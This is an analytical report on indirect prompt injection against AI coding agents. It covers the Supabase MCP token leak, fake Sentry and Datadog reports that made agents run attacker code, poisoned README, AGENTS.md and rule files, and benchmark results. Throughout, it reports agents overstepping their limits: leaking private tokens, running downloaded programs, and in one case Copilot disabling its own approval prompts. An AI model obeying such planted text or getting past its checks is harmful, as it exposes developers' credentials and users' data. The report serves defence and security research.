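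In mid-2025, the AI security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack of this kind on Supabase, a company whose databases sit behind many web and phone apps. In the demonstration, an app stored its customers' support messages in one table and private access tokens for other services in another. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* sets out who could do what:

| Who | Access to the database |
|---|---|
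| Customer | Can create their own tickets and messages through a public form |
| Support worker | Can read and answer tickets, but can't open sensitive tables |
| Developer's assistant | Can run any command on any table |

The customer's access was limited by row-level security, a set of database rules that decide which rows each user can see or change. The assistant, Cursor, connected to the database through Supabase's MCP server with a credential exempt from those rules.

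*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack in which a customer files a ticket containing a planted instruction. When the developer later asks Cursor to list the latest tickets, the planted text enters the context with the rest of the messages. Cursor then reads the private table of tokens and copies its contents into the ticket as a new message, which the customer can read.

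A support worker who fell for the same message could not have done this, because their account had no access to the private table. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data back to them. Users often create it by connecting several MCP servers, but here one server supplied all three parts. The documentation already recommended a read-only setting, which would have stopped Cursor from writing the tokens into the ticket. Willison wanted Supabase to warn users about injection much more explicitly.

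Supabase's fullest reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025), accepts that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards can leak data, but adds that nobody had reported such a leak from a Supabase customer. It also objects that the MCP server doesn't bypass row-level security, which the database still enforces. That is correct but not very reassuring, because the credential in the demonstration had permission to ignore those rules.

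By then Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands in the data, tested the warnings on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It reports that these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it, and concludes that "guardrails alone aren't enough." It considered prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode. An agent that can't write to the database can still read private rows, and it may have other tools for sending them elsewhere.

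Its main advice was never to connect an agent to production data (the live records of real users) and to use test copies or anonymized data instead. It also recommended that users keep approving each tool call by hand, though it warned that they would tire of doing so. The advice is sound, but the people most exposed are the least likely to follow it, because many people who build apps alone with AI don't keep a separate test database, according to the same post.

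Supabase now hosts the MCP server itself, which it did not yet do in September 2025. The setup page on its site fills in the read-only setting and a limit to one project, but both are optional, and a user who leaves them out gives the assistant write access to every project in the account. Supabase's current documentation still says the server is only for development and testing. Narrower database rights are also a general defense against misled assistants, however the planted text reaches them.

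### One record, many readers

After the attacker files the ticket or edits the wiki page, the text stays there. Park notes that many users can trigger the same poisoned entry over time, and NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* similarly says that one person with write access could affect any or all of an application's users. By contrast, a reply from a live service may reach only the session that requested it.

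The expected harm from the chain of probabilities in the previous section therefore grows the longer a poisoned record stays in the database. Suppose a company's assistants search a database 400 times a day, and 1% of the searches return a certain poisoned record. Assistants follow its instruction in 10% of those cases, and they have the necessary permission in half of the cases where they try. That makes 400 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.2 harmful sessions a day. If someone removes the record after one day, the company will probably escape harm. If the record stays for a month, the expected number of harmful sessions is six.

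A poisoned record can also lose its effect without anyone removing it. Better documents may push it out of the top few results, or the company may switch to a model that ignores it, as Gemini 2.5 ignored Snyk's. But a record that has done nothing for months can become dangerous when someone connects the database to an assistant with more privileges, as the developer did in the Supabase demonstration.

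NVIDIA recommends cleaning data before storing it, by limiting its length, converting it to a fixed format and flagging unusual entries for a person to review. This suits narrow data, such as a list of favorite books, where a long paragraph addressed to a computer would stand out. It works much less well for support tickets, bug reports and documentation, which need free text and often contain legitimate instructions.

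If the company kept logs, investigators can find the poisoned record, see when it arrived and check which sessions retrieved it. Deleting the original record may not remove every copy of the text, because a vector store often keeps its own, and other organizations may have copied the source into their databases before anyone noticed the problem.

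## Instructions in the replies of APIs and connected tools

When Mira's agent queried the error tracker about the crash, some of the text in the reply came from whoever was using the invoice program when it failed. This was true even though the agent presented a valid credential and the reply arrived unaltered, over an encrypted connection, from a company her team pays.

A tool response like this one has a sender and one or more writers. Logins and encryption give Mira good reason to believe that the reply came from the error tracker and matches what the tracker has on file. They don't show who wrote the text, because an authenticated service can pass on text from a stranger who never logged in to anything. Mira can reasonably trust the tracker to deliver its reports accurately, but that doesn't justify acting on whatever they say.

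People also make the mistake of trusting malicious text because it appears in their company's own tools. The document-software company Nutrient received a malicious error report in June 2026, and its *Emerging threats* draws the lesson "don't trust input just because an internal system displayed it to you."

### What the connector leaves out

An agent often reaches an outside service through an MCP server. Sentry, which makes a popular error tracker, describes its MCP server as middleware to its API, designed mainly for coding agents that a person supervises. A coding agent can use it to search for errors, read the details of a reported problem, and ask Seer, Sentry's AI agent, for the cause and a fix.

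Information about who wrote each part of an error report is lost in stages. The tracker's database stores the report as separate fields. The tracker fills in some of them, such as the time the report arrived, and the program that crashed supplies the rest. Someone who forges a report controls the error message, the tags, the user details and several other fields, according to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*. The MCP server turns the record into readable text for the model, and in that text a forger's sentence can look just like the tracker's own advice. The harness then labels the whole reply as tool output, which is accurate but doesn't show who wrote each part.

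Stricter logins don't supply the missing information. *Agentjacking* (2026), a commentary published in June, points out that MCP's 2025 security changes govern who may connect to a server and with which token, not whether the content it returns is trustworthy. Sentry's developers already knew of the general risk. A copy of their connector's security notes on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, warns of prompt injection. The first countermeasure it lists is checking a tool's inputs, but in the attack that made the connector well known, the harmful text was in the tool's output.

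### The false error reports of June 2026

Sentry has little choice but to accept error reports from anyone, because a website's code runs in the visitor's browser, and when that code crashes, the browser has to send the report. It uses a key that the website gives to every visitor. The key only lets its holder submit reports, not read them, and Sentry tells developers that it is safe to publish. For years, the worst a stranger could do with the key was send junk reports.

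Nutrient explains why the obvious remedies would not fully solve the problem. A website could sign its reports cryptographically, but it would have to send the signing key to every visitor. Sentry could check which website a report claims to come from, which would reduce abuse, but a script running outside a browser can get around that check.

In *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 9, 2026), the security company Tenet showed that false error reports in Sentry can make a coding agent run an attacker's program. Its researchers used the public keys to submit reports containing what looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem. The advice was to run a diagnostic program, which the researchers had placed in a public software package registry. When a developer asked an agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry, the MCP server returned the false report, and the agent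 downloaded the program and ran it with the developer's privileges.

The program was a test that, according to HEAL Security, checked whether the computer held sensitive credentials, noted the sizes of some configuration files, and reported back to Tenet. A malicious program in its place could have stolen the credentials, and the attacker would not have needed to break into Sentry or the victim's network.

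Tenet found 2,388 organizations with a usable public key, which a stranger could use to plant text. That number is a poor guide to how many were in danger. Publishing the key is normal, and Sentry says it has 140,000 customer organizations, so a longer search would probably have found many more. It's also impossible to tell from a key whether anyone at the organization has connected a coding agent to Sentry, and an agent would still have to read the planted text and act on it for the attack to do harm.

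More than 100 agents acted on the false reports. Tenet calls this controlled testing, but the agents apparently belonged to real organizations. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes them as "real-world targets", and one belonged to a company worth about $250 billion. This is the strongest part of Tenet's evidence because it suggests that the attack worked on agents as companies had set them up. However, a success rate can't be calculated without knowing how many agents read a false report and ignored it.

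The most quoted figure is an 85% success rate, but accounts differ on what it measures. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, reports it for controlled tests against Claude Code, separately from the 100 agents. Muncaster applies it to the most popular agents together, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The June commentary calls it the share of attack attempts on more than 100 agents. In all three accounts, it is the share of tests in which an agent ran the code, not the share of organizations or developers that an attacker could hit.

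None of these accounts gives the number of attempts, which affects how precisely a failure rate can be estimated. If an agent fails 17 of 20 independent tests, its measured failure rate is 85%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. With 170 failures in 200 tests, the measured rate is the same, but the range narrows to about 79% to 90%.

Tenet also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells security for AI agents and launched publicly in the same month, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. Its post concludes that the only place left to catch the attack is in the agent while it runs, a conclusion that favors its own business. The basic finding still looks sound, because the attack doesn't require an unusual weakness and Nutrient independently described a false report of the same kind.

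### An agent that refused

Nutrient's report arrived on June 3. An engineer noticed an unfamiliar alert in Sentry, found nothing about it online, and asked a coding agent to look into it. When the engineer pointed the agent to the suggested command, it flagged the package's name as a suspicious imitation of a real one and advised against running the command. Nutrient's security team then took the package apart on a disposable machine. They found a program that would have sent out all the settings stored in the developer's terminal session, which often include passwords and tokens.

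The refusal is a useful counterexample, but the conditions were easier than in Tenet's tests because the engineer was already suspicious and asked about one particular command. An agent told to clear a list of errors has more reason to treat a plausible diagnostic step as part of the job.

Nutrient thought the report was a criminal attack, but it may have been one of Tenet's tests. The package labeled its outgoing traffic as a Tenet security scan. Nutrient considered the label fake, and OSV's *MAL-2026-5563*, an entry in a public database of malicious packages, also describes it as fake. But HEAL Security reports that Tenet's own test package used a label with the same wording. Nutrient also received the report six days before Tenet published its post, when an outsider would have had less opportunity to copy the label.

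HEAL Security describes Tenet's package as sending back limited information about what was exposed, but the package that Nutrient examined would have sent the secrets themselves, if the session contained any. Either somebody imitated Tenet's test very early, or the test collected more than HEAL Security's description suggests. The published evidence doesn't show which.

### Who should fix it

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on June 3. By Tenet's account, Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and turned on a filter that blocked one specific piece of text from the tests. HEAL Security adds that Sentry said a defense would be better placed in software on the model's side. All of this comes from Tenet, and according to the June commentary, Sentry had published no statement by then.

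Sentry has a good case that malicious reports are hard to block when they arrive. It can't stop accepting reports from the public without losing the crash reports its customers pay for. It also can't simply reject reports that contain commands, because genuine crashes often involve failed commands. Filtering out a specific piece of text blocks little besides that text.

Tenet largely agrees. Callahan quotes it as saying the weakness is in how agents handle tool output, not in any single product. But in its post, Tenet also blames the fact that Sentry both accepts reports from outsiders and returns them as trusted output through its MCP server. Sentry makes that server, which is the last program in the chain to have a record of which field each sentence came from. Sentry's argument is much weaker here, because the server could mark the fields that outsiders can fill in.

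Marking these fields would not reliably change what the model does. The experiments on role confusion suggest that models judge the source of a passage mostly by its style, and the warnings that Supabase wrapped around query results reduced the risk but did not remove it. But the harness is ordinary software, so it could apply a fixed rule, such as asking the user before it runs any command in a marked field. This works only if the service supplies the marks and the assistant's maker acts on them, and Nutrient asks for both.

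The assistant's maker controls the harness, and so decides whether an agent may download and run an unfamiliar program without asking. Relying on the model's judgement did not work in Tenet's tests, where agents ran the program even after detailed instructions to ignore untrusted data. Barak Sternberg of Tenet told TechSpective that by the time the agent acts, it treats the fix as the result of its own investigation, so a warning about outside data no longer seems to apply. This explanation is plausible, but success rates alone can't show why the agents ignored the warning.

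Sternberg also sees limits to what each company can do. Anthropic doesn't know a customer's business well enough to tell a legitimate new package from a malicious one. Sentry can't see what happens in a customer's agent session after its data leaves the server. Sternberg compares this to early cloud computing, when providers and customers took years to agree on who was responsible for what. Darinor's *Agentjacking* (2026) locates the weakness where three trusted components meet and adds that "no vendor owns that seam."

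Users can limit the damage from an attack by choosing which services to connect and what the agent may do without asking, but they have difficulty recognizing the attack itself. Sentry describes its connector as a tool for supervised agents, which implies that somebody is checking what the agent does. But a developer who asks an agent to fix the errors in Sentry is using the connector as intended, and an approval prompt for a diagnostic program looks like many others that the developer has accepted.

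The assistant's maker probably has more responsibility than Sentry or the users, because every tool response passes through the maker's harness. Even if Sentry fixed the problem completely on its side, the same agent would still be exposed to other services that accept text from strangers.

Tenet released free configurations for Cursor and Claude Code that tell the agent to treat tool output as untrusted and require a person's approval before it runs commands from that output. Forkast notes that the configurations don't cover other agents, and that they reduce the damage but don't eliminate injection. It also reports that the problem never received a CVE number, the standard identifier for a known security flaw.

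### The same weakness in other services

In August 2026, at the DEF CON security conference, Tenet demonstrated similar attacks through three services. One was Cloudflare, which filters and delivers web traffic. Its firewall blocked and logged a hostile request to a company's website that contained an instruction. When a user asked Claude Code to review the blocked requests, the agent followed the instruction and changed the settings that direct visitors to the website, sending them to the attacker instead. According to SecurityWeek, this worked nine times out of ten.

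The firewall had already classified the request as hostile, so the system held the information the agent needed, but the agent still treated the recorded text as guidance.

The second attack used Datadog, a monitoring service with a public key much like Sentry's. Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys online. A false alert led Claude Code to run the attacker's code and expose cloud credentials.

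The third attack also went through Sentry, this time through Seer. Seer read a false report and presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent relied on that conclusion and ran the code. This case shows a limit to marking fields by origin. A label attributing the final text to Sentry's software would have been correct, but would have made the advice look safer. To be useful, the mark would also have to apply to anything another model derives from the untrusted text. The email experiments by Chang and colleagues showed a similar weakness, since the agent that ran the harmful program received only a request from another agent.

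Tenet reported these findings to all three companies in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. Neither that article nor SecurityWeek's mentions a fix by any of them. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic fixed a separate flaw in Claude Desktop, which Tenet found during the same research.

### Web pages and documentation

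Web pages are the tool responses most open to outsiders, since anyone can publish one. The June commentary describes a demonstration by the security company Backslash, in which Cursor used an MCP tool that collects basic information about web pages. The tool visited a malicious page and passed the page's text to Cursor, which ran commands that sent the user's keys to a remote server. The tool worked correctly, as Sentry's connector had.

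The blog post *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)* (fatherlinux, 2026) recounts a more recent attack, which a researcher known as wunderwuzzi published in August 2026. Claude Code was asked to summarize a website, but the site returned an error to the agent's normal web-reading tool. Without being told to try another way, the agent turned to the terminal, where the site supplied it with files. The agent refused to run a program it found among them, but it then wrote its own program to read the files, and running that program triggered the attacker's code. The reported success rate was 60% to 80%.

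This is a borderline case of injection, because the site mostly exploited the agent's tendency to work around failures. A related attack by another researcher, veganmosfet, fits the definition better. The site's replies contained suggestions that steered the agent toward riskier tools, and the attack succeeded in 60% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 in Auto mode. Both attacks began with an error message, which is easy to overlook as a source of outside text, even though the model receives it like any other tool response.

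Package documentation is harder to protect, for a different reason. In the Context7 flaw, a documentation service passed on instructions that a library's registered owner could write and that nobody checked. An assistant looking up a library expects to find instructions, and following them is often the reason for looking. The services differ in this respect as well as in who can write to them:

| Tool response | Who can supply the text | Does it normally contain steps to follow? |
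|---|---|---|
| Error report | Anyone with the public key | Seldom, apart from the tracker's own advice |
| Firewall log | Anyone who sends the site a request | No |
| Web page | The site's owner, and sometimes its visitors | Sometimes |
| Package documentation | The library's maintainers, and anyone whose edits they accept | Yes |

In August, Tenet recommended never letting data that an agent reads become an instruction it runs. A harness could enforce that rule for firewall logs with almost no loss of usefulness, because a developer has no reason to want an agent to run commands from a blocked request. The loss would also be small for error reports. For documentation, however, the rule would stop an agent from installing a library the way its maintainers describe, which is one of the most ordinary things developers ask for.

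## Instructions in the files of a code repository

Like package documentation, several files in a repository are useful because they tell an agent what to do. These files are already on Mira's computer when she starts her agent in the project folder, so the agent can read them without a connector, credential or web search. Anyone whose changes the maintainers accept can write in them, and in an unfamiliar project the maintainers themselves may be the attackers.

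The harness treats these files in three different ways:

| Kind of file | Examples | How the agent uses it | Can it do harm if the model never reads it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent instruction file | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md | The harness loads it as guidance when the session starts | No, but the model always reads it |
| Documentation | README, setup guide | The agent opens it for information | No |
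| Source and test files | Program code, automated tests | The agent reads, edits or runs them | Yes, if they contain harmful code |

In the earlier chain of probabilities, P(read) is therefore 1 for an instruction file. For documentation, it depends on the task and the project. For harmful code, reading isn't a necessary step.

### Files loaded as guidance

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects checked in October 2026, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. Among projects with such a file, the median length of the instructions was 818 words, and 98% had at least one rule, most often about code style, building the program or how the agent should work.

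The maintainers may not have written all of these instructions. In 1.6% of the projects with instructions, a software tool had inserted a block of its own text, and 3.4% had a paragraph that also appeared word for word in files belonging to at least two other owners. An instruction file can also arrive in a pull request that nobody has accepted yet, which matters most for agents that run unattended.

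A planted instruction is hard to pick out in such a file because the legitimate text is also mostly orders, and 74% of those orders come without a reason. Day and colleagues suggest that the harness scan the file before loading it and flag or remove anything that orders the agent to act. Such a scan would probably flag harmless text in most projects, since 73% have rules about building and delivering the program, by Zarzycki's figures. Researchers disagree about whether instruction files help agents. If the benefit is small, asking the developer before loading one from an unfamiliar project would do little harm to the agent's work.

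In the best-known experiment on these files, Liu, Zhao and colleagues ran an automated test called AIShellJack on Cursor and GitHub Copilot (*Your AI, My Shell*, 2025). They took five files of coding rules from a popular public collection and paired each with a suitable open-source project. They then planted 314 malicious instructions in the rules, one at a time. Each instruction was to carry out an action from a standard catalog of attackers' techniques, such as searching for stored passwords or creating a new user account.

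The test program opened the project and asked the assistant to reorganize the code according to the rules. The researchers had set both products to run commands without asking for approval. A test counted as a success if the assistant ran a command that at least partly matched the planted request. In a manual check of 339 results, the automatic scoring was 99.1% accurate, and the assistant had carried out the whole action in 89.6% of the successful attacks.

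The attacks succeeded in 41% to 84% of tests. When Cursor chose the model itself, it followed the planted text in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. The researchers compared products and models on only one of the five projects. On that project, Copilot followed the planted text less often than Cursor, in 52.2% of tests with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and 41.1% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Cursor, Claude followed it less often than Gemini, at 69.1% compared with about 75%. The success rate therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a test of one model in one product is weak evidence of how the same model will behave in another.

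Maloyan and Namiot misreport this range in their survey, giving 84% as the success rate for data theft and 41% for attacks that set up lasting access. In the original results for Cursor, sending data out was the least successful of eleven categories, at 55.6% on average, and attacks that set up lasting access succeeded 62.7% of the time.

The user's request had little effect on whether attacks succeeded. In a smaller check with 20 planted instructions, attacks succeeded at least as often when the request didn't mention the rules as with the standard request, which would be expected if the assistant finds and uses the rules file by itself. The wording of the planted text mattered far more, and some versions succeeded in at most one of 20 tests.

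*SkillJect* (2026) found something similar for skill files, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Plainly worded malicious instructions failed every time on Claude Code with four models, but more carefully constructed attacks sometimes succeeded. Neither the 84% nor the 0% measures how safe these products are in general, because each depends on how hard the attacker tried.

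Turning approval prompts back on would have stopped some of the AIShellJack attacks. But in 88% of a further 314 tests, the assistant wrote the harmful commands into the project's code instead of running them. The commands would then have run when the developer ran the program, much as in Unit 42's simulation. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors and contributed a fix for a separate flaw in an open-source agent.

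The assistants in these tests dated from mid-2025, and each test ran only once. In newer tests, agents resisted more but still sometimes complied. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) planted text in rule files to steer Claude Code toward a malicious package. The agent recognized the attack and refused in 16 cases. In 22 cases, about a quarter of the total, it restated the planted rule and complied.

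In three more cases, the agent recognized the text as an attack but complied anyway, apparently because it treated the file as authoritative. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that training a model to recognize attacks may not be enough if it has also learned to obey the files that contain them.

*AutoRedClaw* (2026) included 30 attacks that used text planted in files, emails or web pages to try to take over an agent within a single session. Seven succeeded against Codex (23.3%) and five against Claude Code (16.7%), which was running an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are well below AIShellJack's, but the attacks and the kinds of content differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much the products have improved.

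### Documentation read as information

An agent asked to install a project will nearly always read its README, and installing the project mostly means following the README's instructions. Kao and colleagues tested an attack using 500 real READMEs, with planted text that told the agent to send a private file elsewhere. The attack succeeded up to 85% of the time against a commercial agent that could use a terminal, files and the network. The four families of models they tested in a simulated setting also all tended to comply.

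People did no better. None of the 15 participants in a user study noticed the planted text. With so few participants, the true share of people who would notice could still be as high as about 20%, but few developers read a README as closely as study participants do. Kao and colleagues also evaluated 18 automatic detectors, and none was reliable without flagging too many harmless files.

Day and colleagues found lower rates in their harmless-script experiment, where the user only asked for an explanation of the project. They planted the instruction in the READMEs of 100 open-source projects in ten programming languages. The agent was OpenCode, an open-source harness, running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

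Their success rate is how often the agent opened the README (reach) multiplied by how often it then ran the script (compliance). Both rates varied with the project's modularity, or how far its logic was divided among separate, connected parts. A Claude model had scored each project's modularity from 1 to 10.

| Organization of the project | Sessions | Reach | Compliance | Reach × compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
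| Simple (1–2) | 373 | 92.1% | 47.6% | 43.8% |
| Intermediate (3–4) | 450 | 90.1% | 38.0% | 34.2% |
| Highly modular (5–7) | 438 | 86.0% | 30.6% | 26.3% |

Day and colleagues report success rates 0.2 percentage points higher in each row, at 44.0%, 34.4% and 26.5%. Most of the fall in the success rate comes from lower compliance. If reach had dropped to 86.0% while compliance stayed at 47.6%, the success rate would have been 40.9%. If only compliance had dropped, it would have been 28.2%. The agent almost always opened the README, but it was less likely to follow the planted instructions in a more complicated project.

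Day and colleagues recommend modular code as an easy defense, but their evidence does not fully support this. They compared different projects instead of reorganizing the same ones, and the projects differed in other ways, such as programming language. The attack success rate ranged from 22% for Java projects to 50% for Ruby projects, and Java projects tend to have deeper folder structures. Splitting up a simple program might therefore not bring the same benefit.

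Their other defense has better support because they tested it on the same ten projects with and without the change. They added an agent instruction file with a security policy forbidding the agent to run scripts or commands found in the repository's files. Over 1,000 sessions in each condition, the attack success rate fell from 25.7% to 10.2%. In 17% of the sessions with the policy, the model cited it before declining to run the script. Putting a warning about prompt injection in the folder's name had no clear effect. The model treated the name as a description of the project's purpose.

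The policy probably worked because the model gives instruction files so much weight, which also makes a malicious one dangerous. It would help little in a repository the attacker owns, because the attacker would write the instruction file too, so a developer would have to keep the policy in their own settings. The policy would also interfere with ordinary work, because many projects need a setup script. Day and colleagues call it a soft layer that an attacker could bypass by rewording the planted text.

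Their results come from one model, one harness with permissive settings, and one harmless action. The gap between their rates and the 85% that Kao and colleagues found may partly reflect the task, because running a script is normal when installing a project but odd when explaining one.

Checking a repository for malicious code will not catch every attack of this kind. Hall and Engelbrecht's *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code that used a repository that contained no malicious code. 0DIN, Mozilla's program for finding security flaws in AI systems, demonstrated the attack in June 2026. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) also covers the demonstration and the risk to the developer's credentials.

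Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the user what a setup command will really run, not only the command itself. They also advise developers to treat setup instructions in an unfamiliar repository as untrusted code, whatever the agent recommends. Both recommendations are sensible, but the second is hard to follow for someone who uses an agent to avoid reading setup instructions.

### Source and test files

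Comments in source files can contain instructions to a model, and Day and colleagues' agent followed some of these too. Agents also run source and test files, so malicious code can do harm even if the model follows no instructions in it. Zhu and colleagues put malware of this kind into projects' test and configuration files. Their benchmark, CIPR, is the best evidence on what happens when an agent works in a poisoned repository and on whether written security rules help, although it doesn't test injection.

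The experiment ran every combination of 20 real projects, four tasks (setting up the project, running its tests, fixing a bug and adding a feature), four phrasings of each request, three sets of extra guidance for the agent and two versions of the harmful code, for a total of 1,920 runs. The agent was Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, working in an isolated container with permission to do anything there. An attack succeeded if the contents of a chosen file reached a test server standing in for the attacker's.

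| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Set up the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

Running the tests was more than five times as dangerous as fixing a bug, although the harmful code was in a test file in both tasks. An agent told to run the tests and make sure they pass will usually run all of them. An agent fixing a bug looks at selected parts of the project and may run only a few tests, so it often doesn't reach the harmful one.

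The warnings suggest that the task also changes how the agent treats what it reads. During setup, it tended to check a configuration file for problems, but when running tests, it treated a test file as a tool to use. In one pair of runs on the same project, the agent spotted the suspicious code during setup and stopped. In the other run, when asked to run the tests, it ran the harmful code, then kept fixing failures and trying again without mentioning the code.

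Some of the harmful code ran without the model having seen it. In the test-running sessions without extra guidance, the attack succeeded 44.7% of the time. The agent opened the poisoned file in 72.3% of these sessions, and the attack succeeded in 51.3% of those, which is 37.1% of all the test-running sessions without guidance. In the other 7.6% of sessions, the code apparently ran although the agent had never opened the file, so training the model to recognize suspicious text would not have helped.

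### Why security rules raised more warnings than they stopped attacks

Zhu and colleagues compared three levels of guidance. Without guidance, the attack succeeded in 22.6% of runs and the agent warned the user in 10.5%. With ordinary skills and rules collected from GitHub, the attack succeeded in 25.5% of runs and the agent warned the user in 10.1%. Adding security rules to those, such as a ban on running unverified code, raised warnings to 14.8%, but the attack still succeeded in 22.3% of runs.

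The fairest comparison is between the second and third conditions, which differ only in the security rules. Warnings rose by almost half and attacks fell by 3.2 percentage points, but the fall in attacks is small enough to be due to chance, with about 640 runs in each condition.

The order of events in the agent's loop largely explains this. The model issues a command to run the tests, the harness runs them, and the harmful code sends the file within moments. The output returns to the model's context only after that. If the model then detects something suspicious, perhaps because a security rule has made it more likely to do so, it warns the user after the file has already been sent. The benchmark counts this as both a warning and a successful attack.

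Even a warning given before the code runs may not prevent an attack, because the warning is only text and the harness keeps running whatever tools the model calls unless something stops it. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that a warning automatically block further actions. That would help only if the agent notices the problem before running the code.

The rules may have helped more during setup, where the agent already tended to inspect files. Averaged over the four phrasings, the attack rate for that task fell from about 26% to 19% when the researchers added the security rules, and warnings rose from about 31% to 43%. With 160 runs in each group, the fall in attacks could be chance, but it fits the explanation that a rule about unverified code can only help if the agent examines the code before running it.

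Other agents had much lower attack rates when Zhu and colleagues gave them no extra guidance. The rate was 7.7% for OpenCode with the same GPT-5.4 model and 6.6% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 23.0% for Codex with the newer GPT-5.5. These rates don't rank the agents by safety, because an agent that fails to get the tests running never runs the harmful code in them. In the same comparison, OpenCode completed only 21% of its tasks and Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 37%. Claude Code's recorded completion rate was zero, which suggests a fault in the setup or the scoring.

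The same caution applies to the phrasing of the request. Very short, vague requests lowered the attack rate from 25.8% to 20.5%, but in the example that Zhu and colleagues examined most closely, the agent did less work and stopped before it reached the poisoned tests.

### Configuration that runs before the model reads anything

Some repositories can run an attacker's program on a developer's computer before the agent sends anything to the model. When an agent starts in a project folder, the harness usually runs Git, which records a repository's changes, to find out which version of the project the folder contains and which files have changed. Git reads some of its settings from the repository itself, and a setting there can name a program for Git to run.

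The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company Manifold Security disclosed eight such flaws in seven coding agents in September. The attacker's program ran with the developer's privileges, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. In Claude Code and another agent, Hermes, it ran before the developer had said whether to trust the folder, and in Qwen Code it ran before the developer had logged in.

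An ordinary clone is safe, because cloning doesn't copy those settings. The attack works only if the victim receives the repository as a complete folder, for example in an archive or on a shared drive. This makes it much harder to spread than a poisoned README, which reaches everyone who clones the project.

OpenAI published three records of the same kind of flaw in Codex on the same day, crediting three unrelated research groups. By early September, the vendors had fixed some of the flaws but not others:

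| Agent | Status in early September 2026 |
|---|---|
| goose | Fixed in version 1.44.0 |
| Codex (command line) | Fixed in version 0.131.0 |
| Cursor | Fixed |
| Claude Code | Main flaw fixed by version 2.1.196; a second still open in 2.1.252 |
| Hermes Agent, Qwen Code, Grok Build | Fixes pending |

This is not indirect prompt injection, since nobody is steering a model. Manifold wrote, "The vulnerability is not in the model, or in anything new." Similar flaws let code run too early in Visual Studio Code and JetBrains' editors until the vendors fixed them in about 2021. A coding tool would be exposed even if its model never followed a planted instruction. The vendor can fix the flaw completely by having the harness ignore the dangerous setting or first ask whether the user trusts the repository, but no comparable patch exists for instructions planted in a README.

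According to The Hacker News, Anthropic changed Claude Code in November 2025 to stop it from running the Git check before the developer had agreed to trust the folder. The security company Sonar found that a related problem remained, and Manifold found the original behavior again in a version from June 2026. Harnesses change every few days, and a change to the startup sequence can easily undo an earlier fix.

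*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 flaw in Claude Code that let a poisoned project configuration file run code before the developer was asked whether to trust the folder. The paper also lists related flaws in Cursor, Codex and the editor Zed.

Plugins, which add functions to an agent, have a similar weakness. Developers can pin, or fix, a plugin to a version they have checked. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that let the owner of a plugin's repository replace the pinned version with malicious code, without the user clicking anything.

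Attackers can also combine prompt injection with configuration flaws. In 2025, GitHub Copilot could edit the settings file that controlled its own permissions. Maloyan and Namiot describe how planted text in an issue or a code comment could get Copilot to turn off its approval prompts. Any later planted instruction could then make it run commands unseen. Microsoft patched this in August 2025 by requiring users to turn on automatic approval themselves. The patch stopped Copilot from removing its own restrictions but didn't make it any better at ignoring planted text.

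## Issues, pull requests and assistants that run without a person present

Anyone with a GitHub account can write an issue or pull request, and the maintainers' own agents read it. This differs from a README, which maintainers write and visitors' assistants read.

Opening an issue suits an attacker better than poisoning a README, because the attacker can choose the project. A poisoned README has to wait for visitors, and the attacker can't choose who they will be or what their assistants may do. If the project runs a CI agent on every new issue, posting one starts the agent, so P(read) in the earlier chain is close to 1. The agent also works with the project's credentials, so a successful attack may reach everyone who uses the software.

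Suppose Mira's fellow maintainers set up a CI agent to label new issues and review pull requests because strangers send them more than they have time to read. Telling the agent to ignore strangers would defeat its purpose. When it runs overnight with nobody watching, its permissions depend on a settings file that one of the maintainers wrote months ago.

### Attacks on live workflows

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested CI agents by attacking real workflows on GitHub. For each run, their software created a new public repository, installed a workflow, posted an issue or pull request containing the attack, and waited for GitHub to run the agent. The software then recorded the outcome and deleted the repository. The researchers owned every repository they attacked and paid the bills themselves.

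The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and Cline, which ran OpenAI models in these tests. Not all of the eleven attacks applied to every workflow, which left 23 combinations of attack and workflow. The researchers ran each combination five times with each model they tested it on.

| Attacker's goal | Combinations tried | Succeeded with at least one model |
|---|---|---|
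| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
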